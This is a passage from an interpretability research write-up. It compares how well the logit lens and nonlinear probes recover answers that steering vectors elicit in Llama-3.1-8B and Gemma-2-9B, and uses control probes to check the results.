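The most striking case was capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector at an early layer gave 88.0% accuracy, but the lens ranked the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of questions.

This gap may arise partly because the lens readings come from runs without the vector, and a model that hasn't been steered to name a capital may not have computed one. But Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and the highest reading for capitals was still only 7.8%. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities, so a capital that the model is about to write should appear there. The scoring may explain the discrepancy, because steering counts as successful if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens measures the probability of a single token.

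A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases that the lens had missed, which is better evidence that an answer can be present even when a decoder fails to find it. When the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B had to name a word's first letter, the lens found the answer for 8.1% of the questions and the probe for 91.2%. A control probe trained on shuffled labels reached only 34.6%. For the colours of objects, the probe scored 82% to 88%, but the control did at least as well because a list of ten common colours usually includes the right one. The probe's high score on colours is therefore not evidence that it recovered the answer.

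In the other five cases, none of the decoders found the answer. The vectors may contain an instruction, such as "name the capital", that later layers carry out. A decoder that looks for the capital itself would miss it. Such an instruction would also explain why the Logit Lens usually decoded the vectors themselves into unrelated tokens, even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. Similarly, a probe trained to predict errors could miss a signal that makes a model check its work.
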